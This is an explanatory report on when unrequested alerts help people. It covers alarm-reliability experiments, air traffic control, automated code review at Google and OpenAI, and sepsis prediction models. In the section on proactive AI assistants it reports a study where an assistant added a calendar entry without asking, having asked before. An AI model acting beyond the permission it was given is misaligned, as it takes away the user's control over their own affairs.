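All nine negative effects came from two studies of very similar tasks by one research group. Rein and colleagues point out that the other ten studies alone would give no crossover. In both studies with negative effects, people were handling several tasks at once. In the 19 comparisons where people had only one task, every estimated effect was positive. People who receive an unrequested message are usually busy with something else, so the drone operators are probably the better guide. Even 80% reliability brought them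 no clear benefit. This is a reason to doubt that 70% is a safe minimum, though two studies are too few to support a higher one.

The crossover exists because people don't consistently ignore bad aids. If they did, they would do about as well as they do without one. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability drops below about 75%, even when they would do better without it. Zhang and colleagues had participants sort shapes into two categories with an aid that was right half the time, no better than chance. Participants answered more slowly than they did with no aid. An aid that was right 82% of the time didn't make them significantly faster than working alone.

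The crossover must also depend on how well people do the task without help. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, the ideal rule is to rely on an alarm system if it distinguishes events from non-events better than you do, and otherwise to do the task yourself. This rule is Gooen's idea of relative trust applied to alarms.

### False alarms and misses

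Two aids with the same reliability can affect people quite differently. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target under control while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were 60% reliable, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. The design and error rates match those of the simulated flight study in the table above, one of the two studies that produced the negative effects.

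| Aid | Right alerts | False alarms | Misses | Correct silences | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 | 0.88 s |

The effect of a 60% reliable aid on the gauge task depended on the kind of error it made. Students whose aid raised false alarms took more than twice as long to respond as students with no aid, and were worse at telling real failures from normal readings. Students whose aid missed failures did about as well as those with no aid.

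Dixon and colleagues explain the difference with two terms from earlier work by Meyer. People show *compliance* when they act on an alarm that sounds, and *reliance* when they take the alarm's silence to mean that all is well. In the simplest version of the theory, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance.

Misses affected students as the theory predicts. When the miss-prone aid sounded, students responded in 0.37 seconds, as quickly as with the perfect aid, because they knew its alerts were always right. When it was silent, they kept checking the gauge and caught 95% of the failures it had missed. This checking made them perform worse on the joystick task than students with the perfect aid.

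False alarms did more damage than the theory predicts. Students were slow to respond even to true alerts, and Dixon and colleagues think the students were checking the gauge first. The students still accepted about a third of the false alarms. The aid never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. But their joystick control suffered during the silent periods too, which suggests that they had stopped relying on the aid's silence. One possible explanation, according to Dixon and colleagues, is that false alarms are so conspicuous that people come to distrust the whole system.

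An alert that gives more false alarms and fewer misses can also work better. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a similar joystick task while a cockpit display warned them of approaching aircraft. In one experiment the alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in 80 cases. In a second experiment it made 16 false alarms and 4 misses, so its reliability was again 75%. The pilots complied with the alert less in the second experiment, but they judged conflicts more accurately and controlled their own aircraft better, presumably because the alert missed so few conflicts that they could look away from the traffic display for longer.

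The proportion of false alerts may explain why the two teams reached different conclusions. In the second cockpit experiment 28% of alerts were false, compared with 44% in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Accepting more false alarms to reduce misses may help until false alarms are so common that people check every alert. That would fit both results, but the tasks differed in other ways, and Dixon and colleagues had only about eight people in each group.

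### Crying wolf in air traffic control

The *cry-wolf effect* is the tendency to respond slowly, or not at all, to true alarms after too many false ones. Clinicians' alert fatigue and developers' neglect of noisy code checkers, which later sections cover, are the same kind of problem. The best evidence that the effect is not inevitable comes from working air traffic controllers. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined flight tracks and controllers' actions around 495 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close. It classed 45% of the alerts as false, with rates at individual centres from 28% to 58%.

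Centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that nobody responded to, as the cry-wolf hypothesis predicts. But controllers at those centres showed no sign of ignoring true alerts or responding more slowly. The alerts they ignored seem to have been ones that needed no response. The team's conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), gives slightly different totals, 497 alerts at five facilities with 47% of them false, and reaches the same conclusion.

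Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They were watching the same traffic as the alerting system, so they could easily recognise a false alert, and a true one often concerned something they were already handling. In the cost formula, both the harm from a false alert and the benefit from a true one were therefore small. Someone whose phone reports a problem she knew nothing about is in a different position. Controllers also complied less with alerts when the conflict was hard to visualise, which is when an alert could have helped them most.

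Five facilities are a small sample for detecting a gradual decline in response. False alerts can also be far more common than they were at those facilities. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African airspace, and experts judged 313 of them to be false. The American findings can't show how people would behave when almost every alert is false.

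Other American field data are harder to interpret. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en route centres were nuisances. They based the estimates on how long alerts lasted and on how often and when controllers responded. Because the method relies on responses, it can't easily distinguish a worthless alert from a good one that controllers have learned to ignore.

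### Reliable aids that people underuse

A system well above the crossover may still help less than it should. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes how people generally depend more on an aid as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants, so the gap between actual and ideal use widens. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people worked with an aid that would be right about 93% of the time if events and non-events were equally common and its errors were balanced. The aid also showed its level of certainty with each judgement. People used it so poorly that they gained less from it than pairs of human collaborators gain from each other.

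How much people underuse a system depends partly on what they have been told about it. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which everyone used an aid that was right 75% of the time, but different groups were told it was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. Those told 60% or 75% underestimated how well it had performed, while those told 90% estimated its performance more accurately. An honest statement of reliability may therefore lead people to trust a system too little, although exaggerating its reliability would be a bad remedy.

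Showing people how an aid reached its advice looks more promising. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, a less reliable aid reduced people's hit rate when it gave a moderate amount of explanation, but had no significant effect when it gave a fuller explanation. But a short notification has little room for an explanation, which also takes more attention to read.

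### Unrequested advice from AI assistants

The 70% figure does not apply to language models that volunteer information. Wickens and Dixon included only studies in which people could see all the raw data, the aid had no information of its own, and people knew that it could be wrong. But an informer is most useful when it has read something its recipient has not. In the gauge experiment, the screen also flashed red or green after every trial to show students whether they had responded correctly. Without such feedback, people can't learn to ignore false alarms they don't recognise.

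The greater danger may then be that people believe too much. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made diagnoses with and without advice from an AI system. On cases where the system was wrong, their accuracy fell from 63% without advice to 53% with it, and their false positive rate rose from 28% to 44%. When the system withheld advice it was unsure of, accuracy recovered to 62%, but clinicians missed more true diagnoses. Perhaps they took its silence to mean nothing was wrong, which would be misplaced reliance in the sense used above.

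The timing of advice can change its effect even when its accuracy stays the same. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* tested software that marks suspicious areas on breast scans. When the marks appeared automatically, people relied on them too heavily and tended to miss cancers outside the marked areas. They missed fewer cancers, with no more false alarms, when the marks appeared only after they had finished their own search. An AI assistant could likewise wait until a person has finished a piece of work before commenting on it, but it could not delay urgent news this way.

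Experiments with language models also suggest that timing matters a great deal. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes a two-week study by Liu and colleagues in which 18 people accepted identical suggestions three times as often when the moment seemed right to them. Because the suggestions were identical, their reliability cannot explain the difference. The same paper cites a trial with 89 patients filling in health forms. Compared with a help button, unrequested explanations of medical terms cut completion time by 18% and made patients' reports of their symptoms more accurate. A form gives an assistant unusually good evidence of what a person needs to know and when, and an explanation of a standard term is fairly unlikely to be wrong.

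People may also judge an assistant more by its worst intervention than by its average one. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) reports a human study in which a single misaligned intervention sharply reduced participants' trust. In one scenario, an assistant asked before adding a study session to the user's calendar, then later added another without asking. This would overstep even if the assistant's information were entirely correct. Language models acting as judges rated such behaviour less harshly than people did, which is a reason for caution about the many tests, including PRISM's, that use models in place of users.

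To find a figure comparable to the 70% crossover, researchers would need a different experiment that varied the proportion of false messages while people did other work, included a group with no assistant, and measured how well everyone performed. They would also have to vary how easily people could check the messages, since the evidence from students, controllers and clinicians suggests that this may matter as much as the error rate.

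## Automated code review at Google and OpenAI

Software companies have sent unrequested messages to people at work on a far larger scale than the alarm experiments could. At Google, a programmer submits each change to shared code for review, and a colleague has to approve it before it takes effect. Automated checkers also comment on these changes. Google limits how many of those comments may be useless, and OpenAI has published a formula for deciding which comments its automated reviewer should make.

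### Reports on request and comments on changes

A code checker can deliver the same finding as an answer or as a push. When a programmer runs it from the command line, its report is an answer to her request. If it runs automatically on every proposed change and attaches a comment to the faulty line, the comment is a push, because she only asked a colleague for a review. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI reviewer that works both ways. Programmers can type a command to have their code checked, or a team can have the system review every change automatically.

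Google began showing engineers warnings about their code unasked because few engineers sought them out. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed attempts to introduce FindBugs, a program that searches Java code for patterns that lead to bugs. In 2006 Google listed FindBugs warnings on a dashboard, but few engineers visited it. Later a small team filed bug reports by hand, and in May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% and fixed 16%. Many of the warnings were correct but not important enough to fix.

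In the third attempt, FindBugs commented directly on proposed changes. Google dropped these comments in 2011 when it replaced its review software, partly because useless ones had made developers lose confidence in FindBugs. By 2014, only 35 developers ran FindBugs themselves, 20 of them just once (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015, *Tricorder*).

Code review is nevertheless a good time for an AI system to comment unasked. Authors are already looking critically at their work because they are preparing it for others to read, and they expect some of the feedback to be wrong. They can also check a comment by reading the line or running the program.

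### Tricorder's 10% ceiling

Google's checkers comment on proposed code changes through a platform called Tricorder, in use since July 2013. Each checker looks for a different kind of problem, such as unused variables or errors in documentation, and engineers outside the Tricorder team contribute most of them. To be admitted, a checker must keep its rate of *effective false positives* below 10%.

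An effective false positive is any report that the developer chooses not to act on, whether or not the report is correct. A report of a real fault counts as one if the developer ignores it because she doesn't understand the message. A mistaken report doesn't count if she makes the suggested change anyway because it improves the code. Google's book on its engineering practices gives the example of a Java command that looks as if it searches a table's labels but actually searches its values. A checker flags the command in case the programmer has confused the two. Even if she hasn't, the comment counts as a success if she switches to a less ambiguous command, because the code becomes clearer.

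Before launch, the checker's author runs it on existing code and checks a statistically sound sample of its findings by hand. After launch, the measure comes from buttons beside each comment. A reviewer can click "Please fix", the author can apply a suggested fix, and either can click "Not useful", which also offers a link for reporting the problem to the team responsible. Sadowski and colleagues calculate:

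not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks ÷ ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks)

A checker whose rate reaches 10% goes on probation, and its author has to show progress. Above 25%, the Tricorder team may switch the checker off immediately, though in practice it usually works with the author instead. In 2014 the rate for the whole platform was typically about 5%, and the most successful checkers stayed between 0% and 3%. One documentation checker started on probation, and its author brought its rate below 10%. A bug then raised the rate sharply, and the fix came nine weeks later.

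The button also catches correct comments that people misread, which a measure of correctness alone would miss. One checker warned when a programmer passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function that accepted only one kind of placeholder. About once a week somebody reported the warning as wrong, but the checker was right every time. The complaints stopped when the team rewrote the message to state which placeholder the function accepts.

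But the not-useful rate misses effective false positives that developers ignore without clicking. Suppose a checker makes 1,000 comments, of which 95 receive "Please fix", five receive "Not useful", and 900 receive no click. Its not-useful rate is 5%, even though as many as 90% of its comments could be effective false positives. (Some of the 900 would have led to fixes, since many developers told the Tricorder team that they fixed problems without clicking.) In 2014 Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings a day, which drew 716 "Please fix" clicks and 48 "Not useful" clicks. Most of those findings concerned unchanged lines and were hidden by default, and the team couldn't measure how many of the rest anybody saw.

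Sadowski initially chose the 10% figure "somewhat arbitrarily", according to a footnote in the 2018 article. Sadowski and colleagues add that it seems to suit developers and matches the cutoff at other companies. By the break-even arithmetic, requiring 90% of comments to be useful implies that a useless comment is nine times as bad as a useful one is good. That looks excessive for a comment that a programmer can dismiss in seconds.

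The ceiling makes more sense when we consider the checkers together. They all comment in the same place, and developers who lose faith in automated comments will ignore the good ones too. A noisy checker therefore harms the others, and the formula for a single message doesn't include that harm. Google also relies mostly on developers' trust to get these tools used, since its managers generally don't require engineers to use them.

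Google rejected individual settings for the same reason. When each developer could filter the comments, some stopped using a tool after seeing teammates add the faults they themselves had been removing. Tricorder now allows settings only for a whole project. It also has no severity ratings, so developers who dislike a result have to complain instead of hiding it, and these complaints have exposed broken checkers.

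### Checks that stop the build

Google applies different standards to findings depending on how it delivers them.

| Where the finding appears | What the programmer has to do | Effective false positives allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Optional layer in the code search tool | Switch it on to see anything | More than in review |
| Comment on a proposed change | Read it, then fix or ignore it | Up to 10% |
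| Compiler error | Fix it before the program will build | None |

The optional layer works like an oracle, and it suits teams that have set aside time to sift through doubtful results. A compiler error is closer to a command. The compiler turns source code into something a computer can run, and work stops when it reports an error. A false compiler error therefore does far more harm than a false comment, while a correct error may bring the same benefit as a correct comment, so the break-even formula gives compiler errors a higher threshold. In the earlier example of the moved meeting, raising the harm from 5 to 500 would raise the threshold from 0.40 to 0.98.

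A check that stops the build must also be easy to understand, come with an easy fix, and concern correctness rather than style. Before enabling such a check, the team searches Google's whole codebase for existing violations and sends each affected team a fix to approve. Of the developers surveyed about these fixes, 57% were happy to have received one, 41% were neutral and 2% objected. Google does not show warnings in the compiler, because developers ignored them.

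This strictness lowers recall, because many serious faults can't be detected without some false positives and so can never become compiler errors. Google reports some of these faults in review comments, where a human can overrule the checker. But a reviewer who has clicked "Please fix" will typically withhold approval until the code's author deals with the comment, so some of the changes counted in a checker's favour may reflect the reviewer's authority more than the author's agreement.

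### AutoCommenter's thresholds

Tricorder's checkers mostly follow simple hand-written rules. AutoCommenter, which Google built later, uses a language model trained on about 800,000 examples from past reviews. It looks for code that breaks Google's coding guidelines and posts a comment linked to the relevant page. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team decided what AutoCommenter should post.

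The model gives each prediction a confidence score between 0 and 1. To protect developers' trust, the team at first posted only predictions that scored above 0.98. They then inspected several hundred results by hand and found that about 80% of the predictions below the threshold were correct. A separate threshold for each programming language didn't help, because the model gave higher scores to some guidelines than to others, whether or not its predictions were correct. No single cutoff could have worked well for all guidelines, so the team calculated a threshold for each one from past reviews.

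They also ran the model on complete past reviews and logged its comments without posting them. It found violations in 6% of changed files, but 80% of its comments were on lines the author had not touched, and developers seldom act on such comments. Removing those comments reduced the figure to 1.3%, and a broader search for possible comments raised it to 3.9%.

About 3,000 volunteers began using AutoCommenter in July 2022. Complaints arrived within days, many of them about a Python guideline that Google had changed earlier that year. The model had learned the old guideline from past reviews, so its comments were outdated. The team filtered out these comments because retraining would have taken too long.

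The team measured success with a "useful ratio", the share of positive clicks among all clicks on its comments. After several months the ratio levelled off at about 54%, short of the 80% the team wanted before a wider release. Fifteen developers from other teams then rated about 370 of the comments without seeing the original feedback, and judged 60% useful. Their ratings showed that some guidelines covered several topics at once and some were contentious. Other comments were correct but trivial, such as those about a missing full stop, which could take an author more effort to fix than the fix was worth. Blocking 17 guidelines would have raised the developers' ratio from 54% to 66%. Blocking five more and rewriting the summaries brought it to 80%.

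AutoCommenter's target is much lower than the standard another Google team set for Tricorder, which comments in the same review system. A useful ratio of 80% means that 20% of the clicks are negative, which would put a Tricorder checker on probation. The 54% useful ratio that volunteers tolerated means 46% were negative, nearly twice the level at which Tricorder may switch a checker off. The difference may be justified because AutoCommenter covers matters of judgement that simple rules can't check, but Vijayvergiya and colleagues give no basis for the 80%.

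In July 2023, Google switched AutoCommenter on for a random half of its developers. There was no significant change in how long reviews took, how much time developers spent on them, or how many rounds they needed, and coding speed increased slightly. Google gave the tool to all its developers that October. The trial is good evidence that the comments did not slow developers down, but it did not test whether the code improved.

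### OpenAI's formula

OpenAI's reviewer looks for bugs, which are harder to find than breaches of a style guide. It is a version of Codex, the company's programming model, and it can read the whole codebase and run the program. Trębacz and colleagues want its findings to maximise:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

This is the earlier formula for a push, where B is the cost saved, C is the cost of a false alarm and A is the time needed to check a comment. So p* is again (C + A) / (B + C).

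Trębacz and colleagues don't publish values, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a bug would take two hours to deal with later, checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes a further 20. The threshold is 30/140, or about 0.21. If the problem would take only five minutes to deal with later, checking takes two, and a false alarm still wastes a further 20, the threshold is 22/25, or 0.88. Trębacz and colleagues also note that a correct finding may not be worth posting at all, such as a typo in a comment in somebody's personal research notebook.

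The formula could therefore justify a reviewer that is usually wrong, provided the bugs are serious. OpenAI instead chose high precision and accepted somewhat lower recall, reasoning that people bypass a noisy safeguard, which then catches nothing. As with Tricorder, the formula leaves out this harm to later messages. Trębacz and colleagues call their balance "an opinionated guess", and teams can change it with written instructions, from reporting only the most certain and critical faults to reporting everything.

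OpenAI makes the opposite choice when a checker grades code during a model's training. It tries to catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerates false alarms, since no person has to read them.

Within OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the automated reviewer's comments. Comments on code written entirely by Codex led to a change 46% of the time, compared with 53% for human-written code. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside the company, and over 80% of the reactions people left on its comments were positive.

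### Acceptance and correctness

AutoCommenter allows a similar comparison between what people clicked and what they did. Vijayvergiya and colleagues compared 6,000 pairs of early and final file versions and found that half the comments no longer applied to the final version. They inspected 40 of those cases by hand, and in 80% of them the code's author had fixed the problem described. They therefore estimated that about 40% of all comments led to a fix.

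| System | Positive feedback, among people who gave any | Comments followed by a relevant change |
|---|---|---|
| AutoCommenter | about 80% | about 40% |
| OpenAI's reviewer | over 80% | 52.7% (inside OpenAI) |

Only about 10% of AutoCommenter's review comments received any click, and the people who react to comments are evidently not typical. Tricorder's definition of a false positive includes ignored comments. By that definition, roughly 60% of AutoCommenter's comments and 47% of OpenAI's were false positives, above the ceiling of 10%. Tricorder's published rates come from clicks, so its own checkers might also exceed the ceiling if ignored comments were counted.

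The share of comments followed by a change is the better figure, but like the acceptance that PRISM relied on, it doesn't measure precision. Programmers ignore some correct comments because the fix can wait. A more serious error is that a wrong comment counts as a success when it leads a programmer to damage sound code, although it does more harm than a wrong comment the programmer ignores.

This risk may be greater at OpenAI, where authors often make the change with help from Codex. An author can give one copy of the model a comment written by another and accept the resulting change without checking whether the comment was right. The 52.7% would then partly measure how often the model acts on its own comments.

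Linux developers argued over the same risk in 2026, after the release of Sashiko, a reviewer for the Linux kernel built on language models. In an exchange on the news site LWN, one reader pointed out that people usually assume a false comment wastes time but does no damage. If developers sometimes act on convincing false comments, a tool that catches half the bugs could still make the code worse. Paf (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, thought the worry was overblown, having never seen Sashiko insist on a bug that wasn't there. calvinowens (2026), in *Neat*, reported that Sashiko had correctly found his mistake but then proposed solutions that confused him. These are anecdotes, and measuring the effect would require examining the code changes that followed false comments.

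Software can also misjudge whether an author has fixed a problem. Review systems often mark a comment as outdated when the line beneath it changes. In *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, Alenezi (2026) tested a rule that treats such comments as resolved, using artificial histories of small Python programs. The rule marked the problem as resolved in 72.9% of the versions where it was still present. The programs were built to expose this weakness, so the figure is weak evidence of how often it happens in real projects. But it is a reason to distrust any "resolution rate" based on comment status. A small manual check by Vijayvergiya and colleagues lowered their own estimate by a fifth.

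### Independent measurements

OpenAI builds the reviewer, sells access to it and reports how well it performs. Trębacz and colleagues are fairly open about the limits of their tests, but they give no sample sizes for their headline figures and no number for their claim that fewer changes now need later repairs. Other vendors also evaluate their own tools, and Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) remark in *CodeReviewBench* that every vendor that publishes a benchmark for these tools ranks first on it.

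Their alternative tracks 18 review tools across more than 500,000 public code changes. A language model compares each tool's suggestions with what the developer did next, and precision is the share of suggestions that match a later action. This still measures acceptance, although outsiders now do the measuring. Some of them have interests too, since two work for Greptile and Augment, which make coding tools.

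More than half of the changes showed no human activity after the automated review. The benchmark excludes them because it is unclear whether the developer rejected the comments or never read them. Excluding them is reasonable for ranking tools, but it inflates every tool's score. If a tool scored 50% on the remaining changes, counting the excluded ones as ignored would bring its score below 25%.

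To measure correctness directly, Zhang and colleagues asked experts to judge 150 comments against the code without seeing how the developer had responded. The experts found that 60.7% identified real issues. Across 11 tools, those that did better with the experts also tended to have higher acceptance, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Acceptance therefore seems useful for comparing tools but a poor measure of how often any one of them is right. The 60.7% figure pools many tools, so it can't be taken as the rate for OpenAI's.

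A percentage can also easily be quoted for the wrong unit. *The role of LLMs in patch review* (Alden, 2026) reports that when the kernel maintainer Andrew Morton proposed requiring patch authors to respond to Sashiko's reviews, other maintainers objected. Morton cited a hit rate of about 60%. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), his colleague Lorenzo Stoakes replied that this counted reviews, not comments. If 60% of reviews contain one real bug and each review makes three comments, only 20% of the comments are right. One maintainer who replied to the announcement *Introduce Sashiko* (2026) was already consulting the reviews on a web page but wanted far fewer false positives before they were sent by email. Much as Google does, he applied a stricter standard to reviews sent to people than to reviews they look up, though he didn't give a number.

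The companies have paid less attention to recall, and the independent results are poor. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tests review agents on 584 changes, each known to have introduced a specific defect. The strongest agent found about a third of the defects, and Google's commercial Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. But Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, found that agents designed to identify every hidden issue can bury the real ones among spurious findings. A reviewer tuned for precision will therefore leave many real bugs unreported, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

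## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hundreds of American hospitals use a system that warns staff about sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About three-quarters or more of its alerts are false, whereas Google puts one of its automated checkers on probation when a tenth of its comments are useless. The sepsis system may still be worth having. Researchers have measured how often such alerts are right and, in a few cases, whether fewer patients die when staff receive them.

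### Why nobody asks in time

*Prehospital qSOFA Is Associated with 30-Day Mortality Within Emergency Department Triage Strata* cites an estimate of 48.9 million sepsis cases and 11 million deaths worldwide in 2017, about a fifth of all deaths. Early treatment saves lives, but early sepsis is hard to recognise. Karandeep Singh, a physician quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, says that doctors often can't be certain a patient has sepsis while it is developing, though they can be afterwards. Critical Care Reviews notes that on ordinary wards the signs of decline can be subtle and staff may record measurements only occasionally.

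A doctor who suspects sepsis can order tests and start antibiotics without any software. An alert helps most when nobody suspects sepsis, and so nobody will ask the system about it. The alert also has to arrive early, because its benefit, B in the break-even formula, is close to zero once the doctor has ordered antibiotics, even if it is correct.

### The first Epic model

Epic Systems makes the electronic records that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes from their record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had tested it properly. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. The study counted a stay as flagged if the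 model's risk score reached 6 out of 100.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model flagged 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases (33%). It flagged 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those involved sepsis. Even if staff responded to only one alert per patient, they would respond to about seven false alerts for every true one.

The model classified 80% of all stays correctly, above the 70% crossover from the alarm experiments, but a model that never raised an alert would have been right for 93%.

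Medical researchers usually summarise a model's accuracy with the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

Like recall and specificity, the AUC doesn't depend on how common sepsis is, so a hospital can't tell from a high AUC how many of its alerts will be false. An emergency department alert described in *Diagnostic accuracy of a screening electronic alert tool for severe sepsis* had 93% recall and 98% specificity, but only about 20% precision. Those figures imply that roughly four patients in every 1,000 had the condition.

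### Whether seven false alerts are too many

At a precision of 12%, there are about seven false alerts for every true one. By the break-even formula, such alerts do more good than harm on average if the benefit of a true alert is more than about seven times the harm of a false one. If a nurse needs ten minutes to check each flagged patient, the hospital uses a little over 80 minutes of nursing time for each case it finds, which is not much for the chance to treat a deadly illness hours earlier.

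But many of the true alerts at Michigan offered no such chance, because doctors had already responded. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one of them. At ten minutes each, that is more than six hours' work. This could still be worthwhile on a well-staffed ward, but on a busy one it takes time from the care of other patients, some of whom are also in danger. A false alert can also lead a doctor to give antibiotics or fluids to someone who doesn't need them, which adds to C.

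The model's poor recall may be a more serious fault than its poor precision, because it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. A nurse who was reassured by the absence of an alert would have been slower to notice those cases.

### What counts as a true alert

Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed about what the model should predict. Epic had developed it using patients whose hospitals billed for sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that such a model learns to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians will recognise, and when. His team used a definition closer to the one that federal agencies use, and left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. He said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, since the two sides had defined sepsis differently.

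The results depend heavily on how sepsis is defined. Cull, Brevetta and colleagues (2023), in *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool*, tested the same model at a South Carolina hospital, identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, and found 86% recall and 34% precision. Both were more than double the Michigan figures, although specificity was almost the same (81% compared with 83%). The hospitals and alert thresholds also differed, so the definition can't explain the whole gap. CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019) gives Epic's own precision figures as 16% at a low threshold and 50% at a high one.

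Timing matters as much. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* summarises a study by Kamran and colleagues, in which the model performed worse when they counted only its earlier predictions. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary on medical AI, reports that the model's accuracy was 87% overall, 63% for predictions made before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model's first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so it was probably detecting, in part, doctors' own suspicion.

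An alert that sounded whenever a doctor ordered treatment for sepsis would have excellent recall and precision, but it would never help anyone because the doctor would already have acted. The first Epic model was nearly as late in two county emergency departments, where *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median lead time of zero minutes. Its precision and recall there were also low, at 7.6% and 14.7%.

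### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the new model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They set the alert threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

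| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score needed for 60% recall | Precision per patient | Precision per score, next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 3% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 4% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 5% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 5% |

The new model was better than the old one on every measure in every hospital system. The old model's precision on the same patients was between 7% and 14%. The new model had its highest AUC at MetroHealth, but its precision was lower there than at Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common. An administrator who chose between models by AUC alone could easily end up with more false alerts.

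The fourth column makes a single threshold hard to justify. Michigan had to set the threshold at 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory could catch the same share with a threshold of 37. At Emory's setting, Michigan would have caught fewer cases. The model also did worse in the two systems made up only of specialist referral hospitals, where patients had more complicated illnesses. A University of Michigan summary, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the first version similarly performed worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

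The 60% recall also somewhat overstates the model's performance. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, since the model's scores are unreliable then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses would lower recall there to about 42%.

A live alert can also influence the diagnoses used to measure its accuracy. In this study, patients counted as having sepsis only if they showed signs of organ failure and staff had taken cultures and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, a doubtful case may be counted as sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model went live, but this is only mildly reassuring because the old model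 had been prompting doctors in the same way. The study's definition also excludes patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

### Alert fatigue

*Alert fatigue* is the medical name for the cry-wolf effect, although the number of alerts contributes to it as well as the share that are false. The usual way of reporting precision leaves out the number of alerts. A patient's score updates every 15 minutes and may cross the threshold many times, but the precision of 13% to 26% in the four health systems counts each patient once. When the researchers instead counted every score above the threshold and checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, one in every 21 to 35 warnings was true.

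In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison in a silent trial. They ran the second Epic model, unadjusted, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area without showing its scores to staff. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one, when they counted patients, but 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one, when they counted predictions hour by hour.

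They argue that the usual method makes a model look more accurate than it is. For patients who developed sepsis, it uses the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it uses the highest score from the whole stay. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner (after a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days), so the model has less time to raise a false alarm about them.

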